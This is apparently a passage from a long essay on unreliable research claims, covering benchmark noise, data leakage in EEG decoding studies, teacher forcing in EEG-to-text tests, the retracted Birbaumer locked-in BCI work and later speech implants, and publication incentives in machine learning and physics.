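A rough calculation can rule out many claims of small gains. If we treat two scores as independent, we should take their difference seriously only if it is at least 2.8 times the standard error of one score (2 × √2). For scores near 50%, that is about 26 points on a 30-question test and 6 points on a 500-question test. For scores near 80% on 50,000 images, it is about 0.5 points. Researchers can detect smaller differences by comparing the models question by question, but few readers have the data to do so. The 0.4-point lead of one ImageNet model over another, which vanished on new photographs, was below the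 0.5-point threshold.

Rankings can be fairly stable when a benchmark's designers measure the noise and average it out. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) reports that only 79% of single test runs gave the same verdict with three different seeds. But overall scores from different seeds agreed closely, and about 93% of pairs of entries kept the same order on new tasks. A reader can trust such a ranking to separate strong models from weak ones, but it may put two neighbouring models in the wrong order.

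The improvement on ARC-AGI-3 is too large for these objections to matter much. According to OpenAI and ARC Prize, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% on the standard setup, GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8% and GPT-6 Astra 62.7%, all within 2026. ARC Prize, not OpenAI, designed the games, kept some of them private and ran the Astra test. DeepScaleR and OpenThinker also passed tests run by people who had not built them. By contrast, Qwen's 21-point gain from random rewards was easy to repeat, but it did not carry over to other models or to a newer exam.

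## Reading pictures and words from EEG

Some models built for brain-computer interfaces (BCIs), like Qwen when it was trained on random rewards, have scored well without using the information that was supposed to matter. A BCI turns recorded brain activity into text, choices or commands. Many BCIs use EEG (electroencephalography), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. EEG is fairly cheap and needs no surgery, so a program that could read words from it would greatly help people who can't speak.

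The signal is weak. Each electrode picks up the combined activity of a huge number of brain cells through the skull, and the response to one picture or word is small compared with the effects of blinks, muscle activity and everything else the brain is doing. The signal also drifts over minutes and hours as the person tires or loses concentration, the skin's voltage changes, and the electrodes slip or make worse contact.

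A decoder is a model that takes a stretch of EEG and predicts what the person saw, read or thought. In the best-known experiment with pictures, the decoder received just under half a second of voltages from 128 electrodes, or 56,320 numbers, and predicted which of 40 kinds of picture the person had seen. Random guessing would be right 2.5% of the time.

### Forty kinds of picture

Concetto Spampinato and colleagues reported that experiment in 2017 at CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference. Their decoder was right 82.9% of the time, while the earlier study they compared it with had reached 29% with only 12 kinds of picture. They wrote of "reading the mind" and released their data and code, and many other researchers followed them.

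Six people had looked at 2,000 photographs from ImageNet, 50 of each kind, for half a second each. The researchers showed all 50 photographs of one kind in a row, which took 25 seconds, then a blank screen for 10 seconds, then the next kind. They used 80% of the photographs for training and 10% for testing. Each test photograph was therefore shown in the same 25 seconds as about 40 training photographs of the same kind.

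As a simplified example, suppose the voltage at one electrode rises by one microvolt (a millionth of a volt) every second, whatever the person is looking at. It goes from 0 to 25 microvolts during the first block, from 35 to 60 during the second, and from 1,365 to 1,390 during the fortieth. The ranges never overlap, so a decoder can identify a test recording's block from the voltage alone. Since each block has only one kind of picture, the decoder will always identify the right kind, even if the person kept their eyes shut.

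Real drift goes up and down, but a decoder can combine the drifts of 128 electrodes to estimate when a recording was made. As Ahmed, Wilbur and colleagues write in *Object classification from randomized EEG trials* (2020), the EEG signal "encodes a clock". This is a form of data leakage, because the decoder can infer the answer from the time of the recording.

### Mixing up the order

Li, Johansen and colleagues at Purdue University noticed the problem. In *Training on the test set?* (2018), they reran the released code on the released data and got an average of 93.7%, better than the published figure. They then gave the decoder a single millisecond of EEG from a random moment while each picture was on the screen, and it still scored 92.9%. The brain's response to a picture unfolds over hundreds of milliseconds, so a decoder that relied on that response should have done far worse.

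They also made new recordings with the same photographs, first from one person and eventually from six. Each person saw the photographs once with the kinds randomly mixed in every block, and one to three times in blocks of a single kind. *The Perils and Pitfalls of Block Design for EEG Classification Experiments*, by Li, Johansen and colleagues, describes the full set of experiments. The group later tested EEGChannelNet, a newer decoder from Spampinato's team, on the same recordings. *Confounds in the Data*, a 2022 comment by Ahmed, Wilbur and colleagues, gives the results of both rounds. The table shows the lowest and highest accuracy among the six people, using only each person's first run in single-kind blocks.

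| Order of the pictures | What the decoder had to name | Li and colleagues' network | The same network, with slow waves filtered out | EEGChannelNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One kind per block | Kind of picture | 72.3–99.5% | 37.8–70.5% | 89.9–98.5% |
| Mixed | Kind of picture | 2.2–3.6% | 2.1–2.9% | 2.0–2.5% |
| Mixed | Number of the block | 94.5–100% | 19.2–84.1% | 79.8–99.4% |

When the order was mixed, both decoders fell to about 2.5%, the accuracy expected from guessing. For the test in the last row, the group gave every picture in a block the same false label, the block's number, although the pictures were of many different kinds. The decoders learned these labels almost perfectly.

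The filtered results matter because the 2017 paper described a filter that removes slow waves, and its authors later told Li's group by email that they had not applied it. Filtering clearly reduces the leak. Ahmed and colleagues say that it reduces every decoder's accuracy on the block recordings to chance, but in their own figures one network still scored over 30% on every such run. This error makes their case look weaker than it is, because if filtering did remove the leak, anyone could rescue the 2017 data by filtering them.

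A filter can't do that because it removes slow changes in voltage but leaves slow changes in the strength of fast waves. If a person's fast waves grow stronger over ten minutes, their strength reveals the time just as well as a rising voltage does.

Testing on a separate recording may not be enough either. When the group trained decoders on one unfiltered run and tested them on another with the blocks in the same order, some reached about 40% accuracy, apparently because the signal drifts in a similar way from the start of each run. Accuracy fell to chance or a few points above it when the second run had a different order.

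The 2017 paper also claimed that brain signals could help computers recognise photographs. The researchers trained a program to convert each photograph into a code derived from EEG, then sorted photographs by their codes. Li and colleagues replaced the brain codes with random numbers, chosen only to be similar for photographs of the same kind. On a different collection of photographs, sorting by the random codes was 95.9% accurate, compared with 94.9% using the output of an ordinary image program alone.

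This case is worse for the reliability of a literature than a result nobody can repeat. Anyone could reproduce the 82.9% from the public files, and Li's group replicated it with new people and different equipment, but the explanation for it was wrong. Open data still helped, because the group needed it for half of its tests.

Li and colleagues then examined 122 other papers that classified EEG recordings. About a third seemed free of the problem, about a third seemed to have it, and the rest gave too little detail to tell. Ten had used the 2017 data. About a dozen more had taken data from careful experiments and introduced the leak by splitting them in a way the original researchers never intended. The 122 papers either were cited in a survey of the field or cited the disputed work, so the proportions may not hold for EEG research in general.

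### The reply

Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues replied with new analyses in *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (2020). They concede that drift inflated the original score because they had used unfiltered data, but say that a decoder can still do well without drift. When they kept only fast waves, between 55 and 95 cycles per second, EEGChannelNet was right 48.8% of the time, compared with 21.8% for the model from the 2017 paper.

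They looked for leftover drift in the recordings from the blank screens between blocks. They reasoned that a decoder that relied on drift should assign a blank stretch to the kind of picture shown just before or just after it. Their decoders did this between 3.8% and 9.1% of the time, compared with 5% expected by chance. This is some evidence against a strong effect of drift. However, the decoders were trained only on recordings made while people looked at pictures, so they might sort blank screens badly even if they used drift to sort pictures.

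Palazzo and colleagues attribute the results of Li's group to that group's methods. Li's sessions lasted over 23 minutes with no reported breaks, while the original sessions took about four minutes. Palazzo's group argues that people who stare at a screen for that long stop paying attention, so their EEG contains little except drift. Li's group also trained a separate decoder for each person, whereas the 2017 study pooled data from all six people, whose drifts differ and may partly cancel.

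The complaint about long sessions is reasonable, but Palazzo and colleagues' own mixed-order experiment lasted about 11.5 minutes, and their decoders still scored only between 2.1% and 3.0%. They attribute the low scores to rapid switching between kinds of picture, which they say suppresses the brain's response to each one. They also repeated the test with false labels, and in their main analysis the decoders named the block at most 11.4% of the time, far less often than in Li's recordings. But when they trained Li's network on one person at a time, it was right 19.6% of the time, nearly eight times the rate of guessing, so their recordings also drift, though less than Li's.

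### Forty thousand pictures

The Purdue group's largest experiment answers several of these objections. Ahmed and colleagues showed one man 40,000 photographs in mixed order, 1,000 of each of 40 kinds. Each photograph stayed on the screen for two seconds, followed by a one-second gap. The recording took ten sessions of about six hours each, divided into 20-minute runs, and he usually took a break after about three runs. When the group averaged the EEG within each run, they found a clear response to the pictures in all 100 runs, so he was evidently looking at them.

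The best decoder was right 5.1% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing. With 40,000 trials, the standard error of a guessing score is √(0.025 × 0.975/40,000), or about 0.08 percentage points, so 5.1% is more than 30 standard errors above chance. The result would easily satisfy the five-sigma rule of particle physics, but the decoder is nearly useless in practice because it is wrong 19 times out of 20.

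EEG therefore contains some information about which kind of picture a person is seeing. The group needed at least half of its recordings to reach this accuracy, so the earlier mixed-order experiments, with 2,000 pictures or fewer per person, could easily have missed such a faint signal. A decoder of the same type as the one in the 2017 paper scored only 2.2%, even with all the data.

The argument continued in the journal that had published Li's paper. Ahmed and colleagues reported in their 2022 comment that EEGChannelNet did no better than chance on mixed pictures. In *Still an Ineffective Method With supertrials/ERPs*, Bharadwaj, Wilbur and Siskind (2023) added together many recordings of the same kind of picture, which makes a faint response easier to detect. With this method, two older decoders beat chance, but EEGChannelNet still did not. In *Rebuttal to 'Comments on 'Decoding Brain Representations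 by Multimodal Learning''*, Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues (2024) called that evaluation "ineffective and unfair" and said the claims had no basis in cognitive neuroscience.

Neither side has given way, and all of these critiques come from a single group. But both sides accept that drift inflated the 82.9%, and both got chance results when they mixed the pictures and used about as much data as the 2017 study. They still disagree about whether the filtered score of about 50% reflects what people saw. It probably doesn't, or not much, since the same decoders failed once the timing of a recording no longer indicated which kind of picture was shown. The 2017 data can't settle this, because they contain only one block of each kind for each person.

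Newer projects are more careful about drift. *CrossPT-EEG* (2024), an image benchmark, trains decoders on the first 30 pictures of each kind and tests them on the last 20, which puts some time between training and testing. But if people see all the pictures of a kind together, the test pictures come from the same block as the training pictures, and drift can still help the decoder.

### Turning brain waves into sentences

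Reading sentences from EEG is harder than naming a picture, because the decoder has to choose every word from a whole vocabulary. Many researchers train and test such systems on ZuCo, a public collection of EEG from people reading film reviews and Wikipedia articles. An eye tracker recorded which word each person was looking at. The usual design, which Zhenhailong Wang and Heng Ji introduced in 2022, converts the EEG for each word into numbers and passes them to a language model already trained to write English.

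Researchers often test these systems with teacher forcing. A language model writes one word at a time, and each word depends on the ones before it. With teacher forcing, researchers give the model the correct previous words instead of its own. Suppose the person read "She was born in New York". Before the last word, the model has been given "She was born in New", so it can predict "York" without any EEG. If it got an earlier word wrong, the mistake doesn't affect the later ones.

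Teacher forcing is a standard and sensible way to train a language model. Using it in a test gives the model most of the answer, and nobody could use it with a patient, because the correct words are what the system is supposed to decode.

In *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?* (2024), Jo, Yang and colleagues measured how much it helps. They trained and tested Wang and Ji's design with three different language models, then did the same with random numbers in place of the EEG. The table gives the results as BLEU-1 scores, roughly the percentage of the model's words that also occur in the correct sentence.

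| Language model | EEG, teacher forcing | Random numbers, teacher forcing | EEG, model's own words | Random numbers, model's own words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 39.3 | 39.7 | 13.7 | 14.2 |
| Pegasus | 38.2 | 39.2 | 8.5 | 9.1 |
| T5 | 43.5 | 43.6 | 16.6 | 15.5 |

Jo and colleagues say that teacher forcing raised the scores at least threefold, but the EEG scores in the table rose by a factor of 2.6 to 4.5. More importantly, the models did about as well with random numbers as with EEG, both with and without teacher forcing. Only T5 did slightly better with EEG when teacher forcing was off, and a one-point difference with no margin of error is too weak to support a conclusion.

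For example, for a lukewarm sentence from a film review, BART with teacher forcing produced a garbled line that had "good", "but" and "one" in the right places. It produced exactly the same line from random numbers. Without teacher forcing, which supplies the correct preceding words, the system given real EEG wrote that a man had won a seat in the US House of Representatives in 1946. The version trained on random numbers wrote about a man's degree in political science.

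A score of 14 can come from a sentence unrelated to the original, because common words such as "the" and "of" appear in almost every sentence. The baseline was missing, so a reader who sees only a score of 39 for EEG cannot know that random numbers would score the same.

### A second look with two volunteers

The practice continued after the criticism. In *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* (July 2026), Zhang, Bao and colleagues report that such systems still "generally rely" on teacher forcing when researchers test them. They don't count how many recent papers do this, so the share is unknown. They tested eight models on ZuCo and could not distinguish the scores for real EEG from those for random noise.

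They partly blame ZuCo, in which nobody read the same sentence on more than one day. A model then has little chance to learn which part of the signal comes from the sentence and which from the day. So they collected new data from two people, chosen from seven volunteers for their scores on an attention test. Over eight days, the two read Chinese sentences and then silently recalled them word by word. They went through some sentences four times and others 16 times.

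Zhang and colleagues also made the task easier. Each model had to predict a list of numbers representing a sentence's meaning, instead of writing the sentence. Its score was the correlation between the predicted list and the true one. The eight models scored between 0.09 and 0.17 with EEG, and between 0.01 and 0.07 with noise. Zhang and colleagues take these results as evidence that reading text from EEG is feasible.

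That conclusion is stronger than their results support. For all eight models, the noise score on the new Chinese data matches the noise score on ZuCo, the English dataset, to a hundredth of a percentage point. Separate experiments are very unlikely to produce eight such matches, so the group may not have run the noise control on the new data. When the group scored the words the models actually produced on the new data, EEG and noise again did about equally well, with 16.2 and 16.0 for the best model.

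A direct comparison of the recordings suggests that any signal must be faint. On one measure of similarity, two recordings of the same person made close together scored 21.7% if the sentence was the same and 21.5% if it was different. For recordings made on different days, the scores were 18.3% and 17.7%. Changing the sentence therefore lowered the score by at most 0.6 points, while recording on a different day lowered it by more than three. Recordings of different people were slightly less alike when the sentence was the same than when it was different.

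The group also tested whether more data would help. It trained a model on earlier repetitions of a set of sentences and tested it on the fifteenth and sixteenth repetitions. The score rose as training included more of the sentences and more repetitions of each, but stopped rising when the group added sentences that were not in the test. This would be expected if the model was learning to recognise a few hundred familiar sentences. That skill could let someone choose from a list of requests, but it is not the same as reading a new sentence.

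Zhang and colleagues estimate that the method would need about 700 repetitions of every sentence to match machine translation, about 40 times as many as they collected. The estimate assumes linear improvement, and they warn that it ignores diminishing returns and longer-term drift.

### How far the trouble spreads

The way researchers split their data also affects EEG studies that don't involve pictures or sentences. In three EEG datasets from 74 people doing a memory task, dividing blocks between training and test data, instead of keeping each block together, changed the accuracy of one type of decoder by up to 12.7 percentage points and that of another by up to 30.4. Because the two types did not gain equally, the choice of split could also change which one looked better. Leaks caused the same problem in the studies of civil war, where they inflated the results of the complex models most.

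Splitting one person's recordings between the training and test data can also cause leakage, because a model meant to detect a disease may instead identify the patient, whose diagnosis was in the training data. Federico Del Pup and colleagues compared over 100,000 trained EEG models in 2025 and recommended keeping all of a person's recordings on one side of the split, except in uses such as a BCI tuned to one user.

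Pictures that a program generates from brain activity can mislead more persuasively because they look so good. In 2018 Praveen Tirupattur and colleagues, including Spampinato, published images that a program had generated from the EEG of people thinking about objects. Li and colleagues found that nearly all the example photographs were almost exact copies of ImageNet photographs, down to the background, though some were mirror images. The program seems to have memorised photographs and reproduced them, but Li's group could not establish the cause without the code.

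Brain scanners give a much richer signal than EEG, but reconstructions from scans have a related weakness. Ken Shirakawa, Yukiyasu Kamitani and colleagues examined recent programs that turn scans into realistic pictures of what a person is looking at. The training and test pictures in the programs' dataset came from the same limited set of themes, and the programs did much worse on another dataset whose test pictures came from new categories. The programs probably identify a familiar category from the scan, and an image generator then produces a plausible example of it. If so, the scan contributes some information, but far less than a viewer would assume from the finished picture.

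### Checks that expose these errors

The best protection against drift is to plan the order of the pictures before recording. Researchers can shuffle the pictures anew for each session. Showing pictures of one kind together in a block makes the brain's response easier to detect, so researchers may prefer to keep the blocks but spread several short ones of each kind through the session. They can then train on some blocks and test on others, provided that the kinds don't always come in the same order. Neuroscientists have used designs like this for decades.

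With existing data, researchers can relabel the recordings by block, as Li's group did, and see whether the decoder learns the false labels. This works only if each block mixes several kinds of picture. If each kind has only one block, no way of splitting one person's recordings can separate the effect of the kind from the effect of the block. Owners of shared datasets therefore need to publish the order in which people saw the pictures, so that users can check for this problem.

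Tests of a system that writes text should make it continue from its own words, and papers should report its score next to that of an identical system trained and tested on random numbers. Training on the random numbers matters because a model trained on EEG might do badly on noise only because noise is unfamiliar, which would make it look as if the EEG had mattered. The comparison requires one more training run, which for the systems that Jo's group studied meant 30 passes through a small dataset on ordinary graphics cards.

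## Brain-computer interfaces for paralysed patients

A false claim about a BCI does the most harm when the user can't speak. Many of these patients have amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. They usually keep control of their eyes longest, and can spell words by looking at letters. Some eventually lose eye control too and enter the completely locked-in state, in which they may be awake and thinking but can't move anything to show it.

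### Yes or no from blood flow

In January 2017, Chaudhary, Xia and colleagues reported in *Brain–Computer Interface–Based Communication in the Completely Locked-In State* that four people with ALS, two completely locked in and two nearly so, had answered yes-or-no questions through a brain-computer interface (BCI). The senior author was Niels Birbaumer of the University of Tübingen, a pioneer of BCIs for such patients.

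The team used functional near-infrared spectroscopy, which shines light through the skull and measures how much comes back. Oxygen-rich blood absorbs the light differently from oxygen-poor blood, so the method shows roughly where the brain is using more blood. Eight light sources and eight detectors gave 20 measurement channels over the front and centre of the head. The patients heard statements such as "Berlin is the capital of France" and thought "yes" or "no". The team trained a classifier on statements with known answers, then used it to decode answers in later sessions. It reported that over 70% of the decoded answers were correct, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

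If a session has 20 questions, someone who guesses will get 14 or more right about 6% of the time, so one session at 70% is weak evidence. But three of the patients did more than 46 sessions each, and 70% over 46 such sessions would be about 12 standard errors above guessing, which is too far to be explained by luck. If the result was wrong, the cause had to be in how the team collected, selected or analysed its data.

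Martin Spüler, a computer scientist at Tübingen, reanalysed the published data and could not reproduce the results. In *The Fall of Niels Birbaumer*, the blogger Neuroskeptic (2019) quotes one of his objections, which concerns the claim that blood flow differed between "yes" and "no". According to Spüler, the team averaged each channel over all the questions and sessions, then ran a significance test that treated the 20 channels as independent measurements. Neighbouring channels rise and fall together, so they are not independent.

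For example, suppose chance leaves the average "yes" response 0.1 units above the average "no" response, and differences of this size are common from one set of sessions to the next. If the 20 channels differ from one another by only 0.02 units, a test across channels gives a standard error of 0.02 × √(2/20), or about 0.006. The chance difference is then about 16 standard errors, so it looks highly significant. The team defended its analysis in a published reply. Neuroskeptic found the paper and the reply too confusing to tell exactly what the team had done, but was sure the analysis wasn't valid.

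That objection doesn't affect the 70% accuracy, which came from the classifier. *Thought-based interaction* (Scherer, 2019), an outside commentary on the dispute, suggests that the two sides got different accuracies largely because they chose different values for one of the classifier's settings. Scherer blames this on the lack of detail in the reports, but doesn't say which side chose correctly.

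### Misconduct findings and a settlement

Spüler complained formally in April 2018, and two more people later supported the complaint. The University of Tübingen found scientific misconduct in June 2019. The German Research Foundation (DFG), which had funded some of the work, reached the same conclusion in September. DFG's *Scientific Misconduct* (2019) lists three misrepresentations in the 2017 paper. Contrary to the paper's claim, the researchers had not filmed the examinations in full. They had analysed individual patients' data only in summary form. They had also left out a lot of data from every patient without making this clear. DFG found a further misrepresentation in the 2019 reply to Spüler.

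According to Neuroskeptic's account of the Tübingen report, the paper gave results for twelve days with one patient, but the university's commission could obtain data for only eight. The team had excluded some recordings because of technical problems and others by Birbaumer's personal decision.

Undisclosed exclusions can make chance results look like a real effect. If a patient guessed at random through 60 sessions of 20 questions, the average score would be close to 50%, but the best 20 sessions would average about 62%. The DFG did not accuse the researchers of choosing sessions by their scores, but readers could not check whether they had.

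DFG barred Birbaumer for five years, and the first author, Ujwal Chaudhary, for three, from applying for its grants or reviewing for it. PLOS Biology retracted both papers in December 2019. The authors refused to sign the retraction and stood by their data and conclusions (*Retraction*, 2019). According to Scientific American's *Prominent German Neuroscientist Committed Misconduct in “Brain Reading” Research*, Birbaumer told Nature that his team had often stopped filming to care for the patients, for instance to clear saliva from their mouths. The article also says an expert commissioned by DFG confirmed Spüler's findings, but DFG itself said only that the first outside review "was unable to refute" the allegations.

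Birbaumer sued DFG in 2020, and they settled in March 2022. The settlement ended the sanctions on 1 January 2023, about 20 months early, though DFG describes them as "largely intact". Birbaumer agreed that DFG had followed its rules properly. The court made no final finding on the misconduct, and each side kept its opinion. Birbaumer had told a reporter shortly before that he had won, which DFG denied.

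The investigations and the settlement left open whether completely locked-in patients can answer questions in this way. The DFG examined how the researchers had handled their data and explicitly declined to judge their hypothesis. The retraction removes the main evidence for the blood-flow method but doesn't prove that the method can't work.

Another method has provided some evidence that such patients can communicate. *Long-term use of a neural prosthesis in progressive paralysis* describes three people with late-stage ALS who controlled a BCI over 27 months through their brains' responses to flickering green and blue lights. Their median accuracy was 83.3%. One of them became completely locked in during the study, but continued to use the system accurately and answered yes-or-no questions with it. This is only one person, and success with flickering lights doesn't show whether methods that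 measure blood flow work.

### One letter a minute

Chaudhary and Birbaumer published a stronger claim in the same month as the settlement. *Spelling interface using intracortical signals in a completely locked-in patient* (Chaudhary, Vlachos and colleagues, 2022) describes a 34-year-old man with ALS who had two 64-electrode implants placed in the part of the brain that controls movement. For nearly three months he tried to imagine moving his hands, tongue and feet, and the team found no usable signal. The team then converted the firing rate of a few brain cells into a tone. He learned to raise the tone for "yes" and lower it for "no", which let him choose letters as a computer read them out.

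The team held sessions on 135 days over about a year. On 28 of those days, the patient didn't control the tone well enough to try spelling. He tried on the other 107 and produced intelligible text on 44, at about one character a minute. He asked for soup, for a beer through his feeding tube, and for people to position his head higher when he had visitors. He also invited his young son to watch a film.

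A correct spelling is harder to produce by luck than a correct yes or no. With 30 symbols to choose from, random selection would produce a particular five-letter name about once in 24 million tries. The team asked the man to spell his own name, his wife's and his son's, and he did so correctly on his first three days with the speller. These are the most convincing results in the paper because nobody had to interpret them. Later the team mostly relied on the tone test to decide whether he was ready to spell freely. Three of the authors judged whether his messages were intelligible, and they accepted misspellings if the family or an experimenter could agree on a meaning. For example, they read "kop?f immerlqz gerad" as a request to keep his head straight. This leaves some room for wishful reading, though not much in longer messages such as his request for curry with potatoes.

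It is also uncertain whether he was completely locked in. His eye movements still differed slightly between "yes" and "no" when the team averaged many attempts, although the difference was too unreliable to use.

Other researchers disagreed about the study. The Wyss Center in Geneva, which led it, had paid the Utrecht neuroscientist Nick Ramsey to audit it because of the earlier case. He told Medscape, in an article republished by The Hospitalist (2022), that the data were valid and that the results were "not stunningly good" but proved communication was possible. In the New York Times' *Brain implant allows fully paralyzed patient to communicate* (2022), Natalie Mrachacz-Kersting of the University of Freiburg called the study solid, while Brendan Allison of the University of California San Diego advised taking it with "a massive mountain of salt" because of Birbaumer's history.

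The 2022 paper deserves more trust than the 2017 one. It reports the failed days, the software logged every session automatically, and an outsider checked the work. Its result also contradicts the researchers' own speculation in 2017 that completely paralysed people lose the ability to control a BCI by deliberate effort. They had written that a single counterexample would disprove this, and their 2022 patient is one. But by then his answers had become slower and often impossible to make out, perhaps because the electrodes were wearing out.

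### Implants that decode speech

BCIs have worked much better for people who can still move a little. One is a man in his forties whose ALS had made his speech very hard to understand. Surgeons at the University of California, Davis, implanted 256 electrodes in the speech area of his brain. When he tries to talk, the system decodes the words, displays them, and reads them aloud in a voice like his old one. *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* gives the early results. Nature Medicine published the follow-up in June 2026, and 张 (2026) gives figures from it in *瘫痪失语者独立使用脑机接口近两年，能进行语音沟通并操作计算机*.

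| Stage | Words the system could choose from | Words wrong in tests |
|---|---|---|
| First day | 50 | 0.4% |
| Second day | 125,000 | 9.8% |
| More than eight months after surgery | 125,000 | 2.5% |
| Follow-up over nearly two years | Over 125,000 | Under 1% |

By the follow-up he had used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours, almost every day, without researchers present. He had produced 183,060 sentences, nearly two million words, at an average of 56 words a minute. The 2022 patient produced 5,747 characters in total over his 44 good days.

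*UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) presents 99% as the implant's accuracy over two years of daily use. The figure comes from structured tests, where the researchers knew what the patient was trying to say. In daily use, 92% of his sentences were rated "mostly correct" or better, and more than 14,000 were not.

Several other groups have built working implants. In 2021 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, decoded whole words from the brain signals of a man paralysed by a stroke, using a 50-word vocabulary, according to Scientific American's *New Brain Implant Transmits Full Words from Neural Signals*. The same laboratory's newer system controls an avatar that speaks and gestures at once, according to NIH's *Neuroprosthesis for paralysis enables simultaneous speech and body language* (2026). Another paralysed man produced 90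 characters a minute by imagining writing letters by hand, Science News reports.

*Current status and future prospects of brain–computer interfaces*, a 2026 review, describes two further systems for people with ALS. One recognised six spoken commands for three months without recalibration. A person with late-stage ALS used the other at home for about seven years. In September 2026 the company Paradromics (2026) announced that its first participant had used its implant to talk to her grandchildren on a live phone call, choosing her own words. This is a company's account of one person, but the call was a harder test than repeating sentences chosen by researchers.

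These groups used different electrodes, patients and tasks, so this is not a set of exact replications. It is good evidence for the general claim that implants can turn attempted speech or movement into usable text. How many patients would benefit is much less certain, because most of these reports describe one person. If a treatment works in all of n patients, the lowest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result (at the one-sided 95% level) is

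p = 0.05^(1/n)

If an implant works in every patient tested, the 95% lower confidence bound on its success rate is 5% for one patient, 55% for five and 74% for ten. These bounds hold only if the patients are typical and researchers also publish their failures. We might not learn much about completely locked-in patients even from a large sample of people with some remaining movement. The completely locked-in patient reported in 2022 had working electrodes on many brain cells but could deliberately control only a few of those cells.

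### Live use and stored data

When a patient uses a BCI live, the decoder has to act before the next brain signal exists. It can't learn from later recordings, as decoders sometimes do when researchers shuffle stored data, or rely on being given the correct preceding words, as the EEG-to-text systems did. If the patient is trying to say a known sentence, observers can check whether the decoder produces the right words. In free conversation, the patient can reject or correct the decoder's words.

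Live use alone isn't enough, though. The retracted 2017 paper also reported accuracy from live sessions, and its readers could not see all of the data. Scherer describes another example, in which users had to confirm a choice several times before the computer accepted it. This made some targets likely to come up even if the BCI's output was random. A live test is convincing when the researchers fix the target in advance, know how often random output would succeed, and report every attempt. For text, they also need to check that a language model isn't just generating plausible sentences.

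Most EEG researchers test their methods on stored recordings, which is cheaper and allows fair comparisons. The largest such comparison comes from MOABB, the "Mother of All BCI Benchmarks". *The largest EEG-based BCI reproducibility study for open science* (Chevallier, Carrara and colleagues, 2024) reimplemented 30 methods and ran them on 36 public datasets. In 14 datasets, people imagined moving a hand, their feet or another part of the body. In 15, the decoder had to detect the brain's response to a rare event, such as a flash on the wanted letter. In the other seven datasets, people watched lights flickering at different rates.

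The best methods in all three groups were those based on Riemannian geometry, which had already been winning BCI competitions. They summarise each stretch of EEG as a covariance matrix, a table of how strongly each electrode's signal varies and how closely each pair varies together. They then compare two such tables, P₁ and P₂, by the distance

d = √(Σ (log λᵢ)²)

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of P₁⁻¹P₂, which measure how much one table is stretched relative to the other. With a single electrode, the distance is just the size of log(P₂/P₁). If the equipment doubles every voltage, both variances quadruple and the distance stays the same. This helps the methods cope with some of the differences between recordings that confuse other decoders.

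Deep-learning networks, which the study tested only on imagined movement, generally did worse. The three least tested networks often needed more than 150 examples of each movement to do well, while three better-established ones needed about 50. But the comparison put the networks at a disadvantage, because Chevallier and colleagues tuned the other methods for each dataset and used the networks' published settings. Tuning the networks too would have taken too much computing. The study shows which methods work best without further adjustment, and a well-tuned network might do better.

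The study is also a poor guide to live accuracy. Chevallier and colleagues shuffled the recordings within each session, so the decoders trained on brain activity from both before and after each test example. They acknowledge that this gives an upper limit on the accuracy a live user could expect. Scherer recommends training on the earlier part of a recording and testing on the later part, which is closer to what a patient's device has to do.

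## What researchers are rewarded for and what peer review catches

A brain-computer interface researcher who shuffles stored recordings before splitting them into training and test sets will usually report higher accuracy than one who keeps them in time order. If both send papers to the same conference, the first probably has the better chance of being accepted, even though neither has been dishonest. Rewards like this could explain why the same errors keep turning up, if reviewers don't catch them.

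### From reward to error

Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, which review full papers and accept about a quarter of them. These acceptances help researchers get jobs and funding. *Experiments with the ICML 2020 Peer-Review Process*, written by organisers of that leading conference, states that publications in top venues often significantly affect careers.

The surest way to get a paper accepted is to propose a new method that beats the best published score. Selecting papers this way inflates reported gains even if every researcher runs one honest experiment. Suppose many groups invent methods that each improve on the baseline by 0.3 points, and measured gains vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 1 point. If reviewers accept only gains above 1.5 points, about 12% of the methods will pass, and their average reported gain will be 2 points, more than six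 times the true one. Repeating the accepted experiments would give an average gain of about 0.3 points, even though the researchers hid nothing from the reviewers.

Authors can also resubmit a rejected paper to another conference. A paper with a one in five chance at each conference has a two in three chance of getting into at least one of five, if the decisions are independent. Resubmitting a weak paper therefore requires little from its authors except patience, but each new set of reviewers spends several hours on it.

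Researchers are rewarded much less for checking other people's work than for publishing their own. Most reviewers are unpaid, and in *Position*, Schaeffer and colleagues doubt that conferences can keep out bad papers by reforming review, partly because reviewers have too little incentive to do it well. Someone who spends three months showing that a popular method doesn't work may struggle to publish the result, as Frolov's group struggled to publish its replications in physics.

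### Rewards in two kinds of physics

In a large particle physics collaboration, nearly everyone signs every paper, usually in alphabetical order. Two members who apply for the same job may have the same several hundred publications, so an employer can learn almost nothing from the number. Employers have to ask colleagues what each person did, and a physicist can earn a good reputation by calibrating a detector or finding a fault in someone else's analysis.

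A wrong claim can also harm physicists' careers and reputations. In September 2011 the OPERA collaboration, which timed neutrinos travelling from CERN to a laboratory in central Italy, announced that they seemed to arrive about 60 billionths of a second earlier than light would have. It asked other physicists to help find a mistake. The main cause turned out to be a badly connected optical cable. The whole collaboration was embarrassed, and its spokesperson and physics coordinator resigned in March 2012 after a divided vote of no confidence, even though they had presented the result cautiously.

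The rewards in a small condensed matter group are closer to those in machine learning. A paper has a handful of authors, the first author may need it to get a job, and a striking claim in Nature or Science is rewarded far more than a careful confirmation. A false claim also takes longer to hurt its authors than it would at CERN, because no second team is measuring the same thing. In machine learning, a false claim is easier to expose when the group shares its code, but nobody gains much by exposing it.

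### More papers, newer reviewers

The 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received nearly 29,000 papers, about twice as many as the year before (Verma, 2026, *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*). ICML received 24,661, up from 4,990 in 2020 (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*; organisers of the 2020 conference).

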